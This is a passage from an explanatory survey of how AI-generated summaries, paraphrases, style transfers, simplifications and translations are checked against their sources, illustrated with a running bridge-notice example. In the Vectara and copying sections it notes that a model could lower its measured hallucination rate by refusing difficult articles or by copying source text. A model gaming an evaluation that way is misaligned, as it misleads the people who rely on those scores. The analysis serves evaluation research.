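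Vladika and colleagues also found that search snippets generally worked better than passages from the full web pages, which brought in more irrelevant material. But Zhao and colleagues thought that snippets often lacked context and preferred Wikipedia pages. The difference may arise because a Wikipedia article about the right person is mostly relevant to a biography, while a long news page may have only a sentence or two on the point being checked.

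An earlier study, *UFO* (Huang, Dou and colleagues, 2024), appears to reach the opposite conclusion about articles. Its checker had four interchangeable sources of evidence: human-written answers, reference documents, search results and a language model's own knowledge. It tried them in a set order until one provided an answer. The researchers judged each combination of sources by how consistently its scores separated six language models, not by how often its verdicts were right.

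For questions that people commonly get wrong, adding human-written answers helped considerably. For questions that came with web documents, those documents worked about as well as the human-written answers. For news, combining search results with model knowledge worked best, and adding the original article and its summary made the scores less useful.

The models in that news test were given only a title, not the article, and wrote an introduction to the subject, so they produced many details that the article did not cover. In Vladika and colleagues' test, the text being corrected was a summary of the article. The two studies are compatible because an article is good evidence for checking text that is supposed to come from it, but poor evidence for checking text that only shares its topic.

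### Checking from memory

A checker can also rely only on what a model learned in training, without the source or a search. Early attempts were too lenient. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check InstructGPT's biographies this way, ChatGPT passed 82% of the claims, while human annotators found support for only 42.5%.

Vazhentsev and colleagues developed a more careful method, INTRA, which uses the hidden states of the model's middle layers as it processes a claim. For each layer, a simple classifier estimates how likely the claim is to be true, and a formula fitted to labelled examples combines the estimates. They tested INTRA with three small models on nine datasets, measuring how often a method rated a false claim as more suspect than a true one. Random guessing would score 50%.

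INTRA averaged 73.3% across three models, compared with 77.5% when the same models judged claims using search snippets. With Llama 3.1, the two methods tied at 77.7%, and INTRA used about a twentieth of the computing time. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, reached 84.0% from memory alone. A strong model without search can therefore beat a weaker one with it, although the study did not test GPT-4.1 with search.

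The method uses few enough resources for a first pass over many claims, with searches reserved for the doubtful ones. It is of little use for checking the Harbour Bridge closure if the bridge closed after the model was trained. A model that checks its own writing may also repeat its mistakes. In Yao and colleagues' test without search, GPT-4o gave wrong verdicts on 4.7% of claims from its own stories and 1.4% of claims from the other model's stories. The two sets of stories were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

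### Internal and external checks compared

| | Internal check | External check |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The source text that the model received | Pages or database entries that the checker has to find |
| Stages | Splitting, judging and combining; less rewriting and selection of claims; no retrieval unless the source is very long | All six |
| Cost | Model calls, which cost more for long sources | Model calls and often a search for every claim; $0.02 to $0.49 per biography in Zhao and colleagues' comparison |
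| Meaning of "supported" | The source implies the claim, so the claim is true if the source is | The retrieved evidence implies the claim, so the claim is true if that evidence is |
| Meaning of "unsupported" | The output adds something that the source does not contain | The search did not establish the claim, which may be true or false |
| Typical failure | Passing an error that the model copied from the source | Missing the right page, or trusting one that is wrong or out of date |

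## Summarisation

Most research on internal fact-checking has concerned summarisation. The task has a simple standard in that the source should entail every statement in the summary. Researchers also had plenty of data. The XSum dataset, for example, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by the journalists who wrote the articles.

Entailment only has to run from the source to the summary. The notice about the Harbour Bridge entails output A, which reports that the bridge closed in March after inspectors found cracks in two piers. Output A does not entail the notice, because a reader of A alone cannot work out the exact date, the repair cost or when the repairs should finish. A summary that entailed its whole source would have to keep all of the source's information.

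The direction of entailment is easy to get wrong. Maynez and colleagues correctly describe their measure at one point as the degree to which the document entails the summary, but elsewhere they write that "a summary should entail the document". A checker built on the second wording would fail output A and every other summary that leaves something out.

### Omissions

The source only has to entail the summary, so any selection of accurate statements will pass. Output A passes without mentioning October, which a commuter who uses the bridge needs to know about. "The Harbour Bridge has six piers" would also pass, although it is useless as a summary of the notice.

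The check does catch an omission that makes a claim stronger than the source. According to the notice, the repairs "should finish in October". If a summary drops the "should" and uses "will finish in October", the notice doesn't entail the claim and the check catches it, but a summary that leaves out the repairs altogether passes.

A checker can look for missing content by swapping the two texts, so that facts from the source become the claims and the summary becomes the evidence. Someone first has to decide which facts the summary needed, since no summary should include all of them. The choice depends on the reader, as a commuter would need the October date and a taxpayer would need the cost.

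Faithfulness and completeness can also change independently. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small language models to summarise. Ordinary fine-tuning of their largest model raised its completeness rating from 3.30 to 3.79, while its faithfulness score barely changed, from 0.95 to 0.96. They also trained a smaller model to prefer accurate summaries to versions with deliberately inserted errors. This raised its faithfulness score from 0.81 to 0.86, while its completeness rating went from 3.22 to 3.20. A language model assigned the completeness ratings, so a difference as small as 0.02 means little.

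### Seven kinds of error

An editor cannot tell from a verdict of *contradicted* or *unsupported* what went wrong. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) sorted errors in summaries into seven types. The table applies these types to the bridge notice.

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation error | The verb or relation conflicts with the source | The Harbour Bridge reopened on 3 March. |
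| Entity error | The people or things involved, or their attributes, are wrong | The Harbour Tunnel closed on 3 March. |
| Circumstance error | The time, place or manner is wrong | The Harbour Bridge closed in October. |
| Coreference error | A pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing, or to nothing | Inspectors found cracks in two piers. They will cost £4.2 million. |
| Discourse link error | The order or causal link between statements is wrong | Inspectors found cracks in two piers after the Harbour Bridge closed. |
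| Out-of-article error | The source does not contain the information | The Harbour Bridge, which opened in 1931, closed in March. |
| Grammatical error | The sentence is too garbled to have a clear meaning | The Harbour Bridge piers closed cracks have October. |

The six cracked piers in output B are an entity error, because the number is an attribute of the piers. Out-of-article errors are the same as extrinsic errors in the wider sense, but the other categories do not correspond exactly to intrinsic errors. For example, "tunnel" is an entity error in this scheme, but the word is not in the notice, so Maynez and colleagues might well have marked it as extrinsic.

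As with Chuck Norris's karate victory, a checker that splits a summary into atomic claims can miss the discourse link error, because the notice supports the closure and the cracks separately. It can also miss the coreference error if it rewrites pronouns before judging the claims. It might replace "They" with "The repairs", which would correct the mistake before the checker could find it.

Pagnoni and colleagues had three annotators label errors in each sentence of 2,250 summaries, which older models had generated from 500 articles. Half of the articles came from XSum and half from CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset whose summaries are about three sentences long. The annotators agreed moderately on whether a sentence contained an error (kappa 0.58) and less on the type of error (0.39), so the shares of each type are approximate.

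Errors appeared in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DailyMail ones. The most common types were out-of-article and entity errors on XSum, and entity and coreference errors on CNN/DailyMail. The better models on CNN/DailyMail made fewer mistakes within single statements, so errors in the links between statements made up a larger share of their errors. If that trend has continued, checking summaries one atomic claim at a time will miss a growing proportion of errors, but the models in this study are too old to show whether it has.

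### How often early models added or distorted information

Maynez and colleagues had carried out a large human evaluation a year earlier, using 500 XSum articles with five summaries of each, one from the journalist and four from models. Three trained annotators read every summary beside its article, marked the words that the article did not support, and labelled each marked passage as intrinsic or extrinsic. An error counted only if at least one word in it had been marked by all three annotators.

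| Summaries by | With an intrinsic error | With an extrinsic error | With either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists did about as badly as the models, much as people did in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. Their "summaries" were the opening sentences of the articles, which the dataset separates from the rest of the text. An opening sentence often contains details that the rest of the article does not repeat. The models were trained on thousands of these pairs, so they learned to add details too. The high rates therefore partly reflect the choice of dataset.

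Even some of the journalists' intrinsic errors are harmless. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President without stating that Obama holds it. A journalist who writes "President Obama" has added information that isn't in the article, but hardly anyone would object.

In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the flagged model summaries were true. More than 90% of the extrinsic errors by BertS2S, the best of the four models, were false. Maynez and colleagues did not check the journalists' summaries in this round because they presumed them to be factual. If they were right, annotators had given the same verdict, *unsupported*, to mostly true additions by journalists and mostly false ones by models.

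The study also tested whether automatic scores could replace the annotators. The standard score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one written by a person. Maynez and colleagues measured how closely each score's ranking of the summaries matched the human judgments of faithfulness, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no relation. The three versions of ROUGE reached only 0.16 to 0.20. An entailment classifier reached 0.43, although it was trained on pairs of single sentences rather than articles with summaries.

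The bridge example shows why ROUGE does so poorly. Suppose output A is the reference. Output B differs from it by one word, "six" instead of "two", so it shares 12 of its 13 words and scores 0.92 on the version of ROUGE that counts single words. Output D, about the repair cost, scores about 0.27 because it shares only "the Harbour Bridge" with A. Yet the notice supports D and contradicts B. ROUGE doesn't compare the summary with the source, so a summary that repeats an unsupported detail from the reference scores higher for it.

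Maynez and colleagues then used the entailment classifier to pick one of the four models' summaries for each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% for BertS2S alone to 31.5%, but lowered the single-word ROUGE score from 38.4 to 35.9. The gain is modest, partly because the classifier could only choose among the four summaries, and for many articles none of them may have been faithful.

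*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported lower hallucination rates for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow written instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. On closed-domain tasks, which include summarising and answering questions about a supplied text, the rate was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT. The prompts came from people using OpenAI's models, so they were closer to everyday use than XSum is, but the figures do not separate summarisation from the other tasks.

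### Apple's news notifications

The best-known public failure involved very short summaries. In December 2024, the BBC complained to Apple about an iPhone feature that condensed several notifications into one. The feature had summarised BBC News alerts as reporting that Luigi Mangione, then accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. This was false, and the BBC had not reported it. In January 2025, the feature summarised another BBC alert as reporting that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, when he had only won his semi-final.

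Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps later that month. It brought them back the same year in iOS 26 as an option, with a warning that summarising may change the meaning of a headline.

Comparing either summary with the BBC's own report would have exposed the mistake. The feature condensed only the alerts, so the source text was strictly the alert, not the full article. A checker therefore needed only the sentence or two already on the phone. With the warning, readers have to make that comparison themselves.

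The darts case also shows that the two kinds of check can start to give different results over time. Littler went on to win the final. A web search a few days later would have confirmed that he was world champion, but the alert about the semi-final still would not have supported the summary.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, publishes an often cited comparison of how often models add unsupported content. Each model summarises the same set of articles, and a detector compares each summary with its article. The leading models' scores grew closer together, so in late 2025 Vectara replaced the original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones.

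The new set covers ten fields, including law, medicine, sport and finance, and some articles are as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are straightforward, such as a first-person news piece about panic attacks, and the rest are difficult, such as a page from a technical manual on how an electronic device starts up. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on them.

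The prompt requires the model to use only the passage, keep its tone and output only a summary, which may not exceed 20% of the original's length. For the 27-word bridge notice, that would allow five words, such as "Harbour Bridge closed in March". Omitting the rest of the notice would not affect the hallucination rate.

The detector gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and a model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that score below 0.5. A summary with one wrong date can therefore count the same as one that is mostly invented, and a rate of 10% does not mean that 10% of the statements are wrong. The detector also makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper from Vectara, proposes another method because of the limitations of current detectors.

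A model may refuse to summarise a text that is unreadable or has too little content, and the prompt gives it a fixed sentence for doing so. Vectara leaves refusals out when it calculates the hallucination rate, which could reward a model for avoiding difficult articles. Suppose a model would get 100 of 1,000 summaries wrong, a rate of 10%. If it refused 50 of those 100 articles, it would have 50 errors in 950 summaries, a rate of 5.3%. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, the percentage of articles that a model summarised. Its chart of the 25 best models included only those with an answer rate of at least 95%, which the model in this example would just meet.

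At the relaunch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Several models that reason at length before answering did much worse. Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. These figures are from late 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of these.

Vectara reported the reasoning models' high rates but did not explain them. These models may be drawing conclusions from the passage, which the prompt forbids. For example, a summary of the bridge notice might state that the bridge was unsafe, which is a sensible inference from the cracks but is not in the notice.

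Another possibility is that they write longer summaries, which have more chances to contain an error. If each claim independently had a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with five claims would contain an error about 5% of the time and one with 15 claims about 14% of the time. A model that wrote the longer summaries would have almost three times the error rate, even though its individual claims were just as reliable. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, so readers can at least see whether two models with different rates also wrote different amounts.

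The error rates of BertS2S (73%), InstructGPT (21%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (3.3%) are not evidence of progress, because the texts, instructions and ways of judging errors differed. Even Vectara's rates rose when it introduced the harder articles. It is safer to compare models that the same detector scored on the same articles.

### The copying problem

A system can pass every internal check by copying its source. As Maynez and colleagues point out, a document always entails its own first sentence, so a program that returned only that sentence would never produce an unsupported claim. Vectara's prompt limits the length of a summary but does not require the model to use its own words, so a model could copy a fifth of each article and still comply.

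Copying made one older model look more reliable than it was. Pagnoni and colleagues tested a pointer-generator network, which can copy words directly from the source. On CNN/DailyMail, where whole sentences from the article often make an acceptable summary, 26% of its summaries contained an error, compared with 74% for a similar model without the copying mechanism. On XSum, which calls for a newly written sentence, the same design made errors on more than 96% of articles.

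In Maynez and colleagues' study, this design (PtGen in the table) made the fewest extrinsic errors, which bring in material from outside the article, and the most intrinsic errors, which combine the article's own words wrongly.

A faithfulness score therefore needs to be read beside a measure of abstraction, meaning how far the summary departs from the wording of the source. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, propose such a measure. Let *c*<sub>S</sub> be the share of the summary's words that also occur in the source, and *c*<sub>R</sub> the same share for a summary written by a person. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their abstraction ratio is

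AR = (1 − *c*<sub>S</sub>)³ / (1 − *c*<sub>R</sub>)³

A ratio of 1 means that the model used new words as freely as the person did, and a ratio near 0 means that it mostly copied. In a small test with 50 articles from each dataset, BART and DistilBART, both trained on CNN/DailyMail, took about 97% of their words from the source on both datasets. The journalists' summaries on XSum took 61% of their words from the source. The two models' ratios were therefore close to 0, and a high faithfulness score alone would not show that they had hardly rewritten anything.

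Katwe and colleagues also use the ratio to look for hallucinations, but it is much less convincing for this purpose. They calculate it for pairs of neighbouring words and treat anything above 2 as a high risk. Because the formula cubes both shares, a summary exceeds 2 when its share of new word pairs is only 26% higher than the reference's. On CNN/DailyMail, this threshold flagged 22 of the 50 summaries by a third model, Pegasus. They did not have people check the flagged summaries for errors, so some may have been good paraphrases.

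The ratio can also miss real errors. Output B contradicts the bridge notice, but every word in it, including "six", appears somewhere in the notice. Its overlap is therefore 100% and its ratio for single words is 0, the safest possible score. Abstraction can show whether a model has rewritten the text, but checking whether the rewrite is correct requires comparing its meaning with the source.

Some users want copied text, such as a lawyer who may prefer a clause's exact words to a paraphrase, and then a ratio near 0 is not a fault. But an exact extract can still mislead if it leaves out a qualification in the next sentence. If a contract lets a tenant leave after six months and the next sentence requires two months' notice, an extract of only the first sentence will pass a check against the source but omit the notice requirement.

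### Long and multiple sources

When Vectara divided its articles into ten groups by length, hallucination rates generally rose with length. Difficult articles also had higher rates than simple ones. Long texts may be harder for the models to summarise accurately, but the 20% limit on summary length also allows longer summaries of longer articles, so some of the increase may come from summaries that contain more claims.

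*From Single to Multi* tested how well five language models summarise several documents at once, using sets of news articles and conversations. Each model had to summarise the information on a given topic. On average, up to 75% of a summary's content was hallucinated, and hallucinations were more common towards the end of the summary.

The 75% figure is much higher than Vectara's, but it covers a broader range of errors. People examined more than 700 individual points in the summaries and found that most errors came from not following the instructions or from being too generic. For example, "residents have concerns about transport" might be too vague to count as a correct answer even if the documents support it. The 75% is also a share of the content, whereas Vectara counts whole summaries.

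The same study asked for summaries about topics that the documents did not cover. GPT-4o still wrote a summary 44% of the time, and GPT-3.5-turbo about 79%. An internal check should be good at catching these summaries, since nothing in the documents can support them.

A verdict is harder to give when the documents disagree. Suppose a model receives both the bridge notice, with its repair cost of £4.2 million, and the contractor's invoice for £2.4 million. A claim is *supported* if a reader who accepts the evidence must also accept the claim, but nobody can accept both figures for the same bill. Treating the two documents as one body of evidence therefore gives no sensible verdict on either figure.

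The checker can instead compare the claim with each document and keep the results separate. The notice then supports "Repairs will cost £4.2 million" and the invoice contradicts it, so an editor can see the conflict. A checker that kept only the most favourable result would pass this claim, and would also pass a summary that gave £2.4 million. The most faithful summary would attribute each figure to its document. A summary that gives one figure without mentioning the disagreement omits something important, and an entailment check overlooks this kind of fault.

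Checking documents one at a time can miss support for claims that depend on more than one of them. If one notice gives 3 March as the date of the closure and another gives 3 October as the date of the reopening, a checker needs both notices to confirm that the closure lasted seven months. A checker therefore needs to read the documents together to find this kind of support and separately to find conflicts.

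Some apparent conflicts between source documents are only updates. For example, a council might first announce that repairs will finish in October, then announce in June that they will finish in December. A summary that gives October as the finish date agrees with the first notice but is out of date. To catch this, the checker needs the date of each document and an indication that the later one replaces the earlier.

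## Paraphrase, style transfer and other rewriting tasks

A summary can leave out most of its source, so checking it only requires testing whether the source entails the summary. But someone who asks a model to reword a contract clause or make an email more polite usually wants to keep all of the content, so an omission is as much a mistake as an addition. Checking this kind of rewrite also requires testing whether the output entails the source.

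### Entailment in both directions

Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, treat two sentences as paraphrases if and only if each entails the other. The table applies this test to four rewrites of one sentence about the Harbour Bridge, "Inspectors found cracks in two of the bridge's six piers."

| Rewrite | Source entails rewrite? | Rewrite entails source? | Result |
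|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the six piers of the bridge had cracks, inspectors found. | Yes | Yes | Paraphrase |
| Some piers were cracked. | Yes | No | Lost information |
| Inspectors found deep cracks in two of the bridge's six piers. | No | Yes | Added information |
| Inspectors found rust in two of the bridge's six piers. | No | No | Changed information |

"Some piers were cracked" would be acceptable as a summary but not as a paraphrase, because it leaves out how many piers have cracks, how many piers there are and who found the damage.

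Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, expresses the difference in set notation. If *F*(*T*) is the set of facts that a text *T* expresses, the one-way test is *F*(output) ⊆ *F*(source) and the two-way test is *F*(output) = *F*(source). To cover "some piers", *F*(*T*) has to include whatever follows from the text as well as what it states.

For a longer text, a checker can split both the source and the output into claims. Precision is the share of the output's claims that the source supports (*S* / *N* again), and recall is the share of the source's claims that the output supports.

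If a rewrite keeps four of a notice's five claims and adds nothing, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.8. A rewrite should keep every fact in its source, so checking it for missing content is simpler than checking a summary, where someone must first decide which facts were needed.

The two-way test does not detect changes in emphasis. "Only two of the six piers had cracks" and "As many as two of the six piers had cracks" give the same count, but the first sounds reassuring and the second alarming.

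Keeping the whole meaning of a sentence while changing its wording is difficult even for people. Nighojkar and Licato offered online workers up to $1 for a sentence that meant the same as a given one but looked as different as possible. Only 65% of the 5,007 attempts passed an entailment model's check that each sentence implied the other, although the model may have wrongly failed some of them. When a small language model was given the same task, its sentences tended to lose the original meaning as their wording moved further from the original, so the freest rewrites most need checking.

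### Same words, different meaning

"The bridge closed in March and should reopen in October" contains the same words as "The bridge closed in October and should reopen in March". A measure that only counts shared words gives this pair a perfect score, but neither sentence entails the other.

In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built 108,463 sentence pairs to test this weakness. One pair is "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Another is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

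To make such pairs, a program labelled the words in a sentence by type, such as place names or adjectives. It then swapped words of the same type, and a language model picked the results that read naturally. Most swaps changed the meaning, so the researchers also translated sentences into German and back, which usually produced paraphrases. Five people judged each pair.

BERT, then among the best language models at detecting paraphrases, scored over 90% on pairs of questions from the website Quora after training on similar pairs. It scored 33% on pairs made by swapping words in Quora questions. Only 31% of those word-swap pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a program that answered "paraphrase" every time. The Quora training data had encouraged this answer, because about 80% of its pairs with identical words were paraphrases. Adding some 12,000 word-swap pairs to the training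 data raised BERT's score to 85%, but a model that ignored word order could not learn the task at all.

Swapping words doesn't always change the meaning. Two of the five judges called a pair of questions paraphrases when one asked why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the other reversed the centuries. If one thing differs from another, the second also differs from the first. A rule that rejects every swap would therefore be too strict, so a checker has to work out what the new order means.

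### Small changes in large rewrites

Current language models can usually tell the two flights apart, but they can miss a changed qualifier when the text around it has changed too. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one error in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent" or "often" with "always". One version of each passage left the rest unchanged, while in another a language model reworded everything except the altered sentence. Four models then judged whether each version preserved the original meaning.

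The judges saw the reworded versions a second time with a checklist of details to compare, such as certainty, frequency and scope. The table shows the share of altered passages that each judge wrongly approved.

| Judge | Only the planted change | Rest of passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
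| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The judges sometimes detected the change. DeepSeek approved one passage while describing "a minor 'often' to 'always' shift" in its explanation, so it had detected the difference but did not count it as a change of meaning. The checklist helped because it specified which differences mattered.

The study doesn't measure how many good paraphrases the checklist would reject, because its only acceptable rewrites were copies of the original with a heading added. GLM with the checklist still rejected 8 of the 77 copies. Of the 24 reworded passages that Kaliutau reviewed, 20 seemed to contain a further shift in meaning. That gave the judges more reason to reject them, which makes the high approval rates more worrying.

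### Separating content from style

Style transfer changes one attribute of a text, such as its formality, while keeping the rest. An internal check should apply the two-way test only to the content that the instruction requires to stay the same.

This check suits formality transfer because a model can usually change the tone of a text without changing its facts. Suppose a user wants a formal version of "Harbour Bridge is shut cos they found cracks in two of the six piers". Replacing "shut" with "closed" and "cos" with "because" passes the check in both directions. If the model also replaces "they" with "inspectors", the check flags "inspectors" as an addition, because "they" could have been engineers or divers.

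*Casual as an Anchor* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty of informal-to-formal rewriting to vague informal text, which leaves the model to guess the missing information. A model can also lose information that was clear in the source. GPT-4.1-nano turned "good god how old are you" into "One may wonder about the age of the individual in question", which no longer shows that the question was about the person being addressed.

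In *Don't Lose the Message While Paraphrasing*, Babakov, Dale and colleagues studied formality transfer on dialogues in which certain details, such as names, must survive the rewrite. A checker can begin by searching the output for each detail. It must also check what the sentences mean, because a rewrite could keep both cities in a flight booking but reverse the direction of travel.

Checking against the source works much less well for sentiment transfer. If a user wants a negative version of "The food was great", "The food was awful" is a success, but it contradicts the source by design. An ordinary internal check would reject it and pass an output that left the review unchanged.

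A rewrite that changes a review's sentiment should keep its subject. *"Slow Service" → "Great Food"* (Zhu and Bhat, 2022) illustrates a failure in its title, where the new text has the right sentiment but is about something else. A checker could catch this by confirming that both texts discuss the service, ignoring the opinion. This works for "The service was slow" but is harder to apply to "We waited 40 minutes for our food". The wait is both a fact and the complaint, so a positive version may have to change the fact, and the user has to decide whether that is acceptable.

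### How researchers measure content preservation

The most common measure for style transfer is BLEU, which counts the words and word sequences that two texts share. A second approach uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The usual similarity score for two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

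A score of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Entailment models offer a third approach. In 2022, Babakov and colleagues compared 57 measures and proposed a new one based on two-way entailment. It was the best at recognising paraphrases but only matched the best of the others on style transfer, possibly because a successful change of style can break entailment.

Embedding scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) paired positive and negative reviews at random and still got an average content preservation score of 0.863. A system that scored 0.9 on those reviews would be only slightly above the score for random pairs.

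Embedding similarity can also rank a false near-copy above a faithful rewrite. Adeola tested a small embedding model on 8,327 texts, each paired with a near-copy that changed a fact and a wordy rewrite that kept the facts. In the near-copy of one physics abstract about a magnesium surface, for example, "beryllium" replaced "magnesium". The near-copy scored as more similar to the original than the rewrite did in 99.58% of cases. This is partly because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, but the near-copies also scored higher on average when compared with only the shortest rewrites.

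Adeola then trained the model to put the faithful rewrite first, and it succeeded in 29% of cases, up from 0.42%. The training made the model worse at judging summaries. The correlation between its scores and expert ratings of their consistency with the source fell from 0.21 to 0.02, probably because it had learned to penalise omissions. A measure designed for the two-way test can be a poor choice for a task that needs the test in only one direction.

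*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared human revisions of essays with revisions by a language model that had been given expert feedback. The model's revisions shifted the essays' embeddings more, even when it was told to make minimal edits. This suggests that "minimal" edits need checking, but embeddings can shift because of style as well as content, so the result doesn't show how many statements changed.

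Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, examined why similarity scores had agreed fairly well with human judgments in earlier studies. They suspected that good rewrites in the existing data happened to stay close to the source wording. They therefore built a test set of 500 outputs with two rewrites of each source sentence. One changed the style strongly but kept the content, while the other stayed closer to the original wording but contained an error.

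In one source sentence, the president of China was having lunch with the Brazilian president. In the first rewrite, the "Great Presidents" strengthened their countries' ties over lunch. The second rewrite kept more of the wording but replaced the Brazilian president with the "first lady". The table gives the correlation between each measure and human ratings of content preservation, where 1 is perfect agreement and a negative number means that the measure tended to give higher scores to rewrites that people rated lower.

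| Measure | Earlier datasets | New test set | Sentiment examples in new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.82 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.50 |
| BERTScore, which compares embeddings word by word | 0.69 | 0.11 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, told which style was requested | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

These figures show why a checker needs to know which change the user requested. Llama 3 had that information, while the other three measures could not distinguish a requested change from a mistake. The figures are not an estimate of how often similarity scores fail in ordinary use, because the new set was designed to be hard for those scores and only 50 of its outputs involve sentiment.

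Pauli and colleagues also proposed a cheaper measure for smaller models. It estimates how likely each word (or piece of a word) in the output would be under three instructions: rewrite the source in the new style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. For an output of *n* words, the score is

*C* = (1/*n*) Σ log max(*p*<sub>style</sub>, *p*<sub>paraphrase</sub>, *p*<sub>repeat</sub>)

A word lowers the score only if it is unlikely under all three instructions. "Great" is likely in a positive rewrite, but "first lady" is hard to explain as style, paraphrase or repetition. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this measure reached a correlation of 0.57 on the new test set, well above those of the similarity scores. It showed no reliable correlation on the sentiment examples, which again were the hardest to separate into style and content.

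### When the facts are supposed to change

*Text Fact Transfer* (Balepur, Huang and Chang, 2023) defines a task that reverses style transfer. The model keeps the style of a text but replaces its facts with facts about a new topic, taking the new facts from a separate collection. For example, "Ibuprofen is used to relieve pain" becomes "Melatonin is used to promote sleep".

Their system finds each fact that has to change by generating a question that the fact answers, such as "Why is Ibuprofen used?" It then puts the new topic into the question and searches the collection for an answer, which must be the same kind of thing as the original. When the source gave Joseph Stalin's political party, another model they tested wrote that Nelson Mandela "belongs to Rhodesia", which is false and names a country instead of a party.

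An internal check is still possible because the model's input includes the facts, but the checker should treat the two parts of that input differently. Suppose a council wants to reuse the Harbour Bridge notice for another bridge and supplies an inspection report on that other bridge. The checker should compare the facts in the new notice with the report and use the old notice only to judge the style. If it accepted facts found in either document, it would fail to flag a £4.2 million repair cost left over from the Harbour Bridge notice.

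### Simplification

Simplification replaces difficult language with easier language and usually drops some detail. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) divides simplification errors into insertions, deletions and substitutions. In its examples, an insertion adds a destination, Alaska, to "I went on a trip last week", a deletion reduces "Yesterday I bought a bagel" to "I bought it", and a substitution changes a shelter's 100 cats and 200 dogs to 200 of each. Insertions lower precision, deletions lower recall, and substitutions can lower both.

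Annotators compared sentences from news stories with simpler versions by professional editors. In 84% of the pairs, the simpler sentence left out more than trivial information, and in 43% it left out the main idea. Many of these omissions were probably harmless, because the editors had rewritten whole articles and a detail missing from one sentence could appear in the next. A check of a simplified text should therefore compare whole documents, or at least include the neighbouring sentences.

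Substitutions were rare in the editors' work, at about 5%, but the models generally made more of them than their training data contained. The usual similarity scores are of little help in finding them. BERTScore's correlation with severity was −0.75 for deletions, meaning it tended to fall as more information disappeared, but only −0.13 for substitutions. The annotators agreed poorly on substitutions, which may partly explain the weak correlation.

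A small change can matter a great deal in medicine. In one case, a model simplified a sentence reporting no difference in operating time or complication rates into one stating that there was not enough evidence to tell whether an important difference existed. Because the source reported a result rather than insufficient evidence, it does not entail the simplification.

The forward test should apply to every claim in a simplified text except background explanations that the instruction allows. The reverse test should apply only to the main points and to qualifications that change them, because simplifying a text often means dropping minor details.

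### Translation

A translation should pass the check in both directions, but the checker has to compare text in two languages. It can use a model that reads both, or translate the output back into the source language and compare the result with the original.

Translating a text back into its original language can hide a mistake in the translation. The German word "Pier" means a landing stage, while the pier of a bridge is a "Pfeiler". If a model translates the Harbour Bridge notice into German and uses "Pier", a second model may turn the word back into the English "pier". The English texts then match, although the German version describes cracks in a landing stage.

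Grammar can also force a translation to add or lose small details. German distinguishes "Arzt", a male doctor, from "Ärztin", a female one, so translating "Ärztin" as "doctor" loses information that a strict reverse test would flag. A checker has to tolerate such differences unless they matter to the text.

Sometimes a translation has little to do with its source. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, tried to detect such translations by measuring attention, the weight that a model gives to each source word as it writes. They used 3,414 German-to-English translations, 324 of them hallucinated. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the best scores were 0.96 for detecting completely detached translations and 0.77 for those that were largely but not completely detached.

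The method did much worse on summaries. It classified 57% to 58% correctly, averaged over faithful and unfaithful ones, while a model trained to compare texts reached 70% to 74%. A model can attend strongly to the right source words and still misstate them. Attention can therefore help detect translations that ignore their source, but detecting ordinary mistranslations requires comparing meanings.

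### Text from tables

Companies use language models to turn structured data into text, such as a description of a restaurant based on its database entry. The database entry is the source text, and checking the description means confirming that the entry supports each claim. If the description has to include every field in the entry, checking also means confirming that none are missing.

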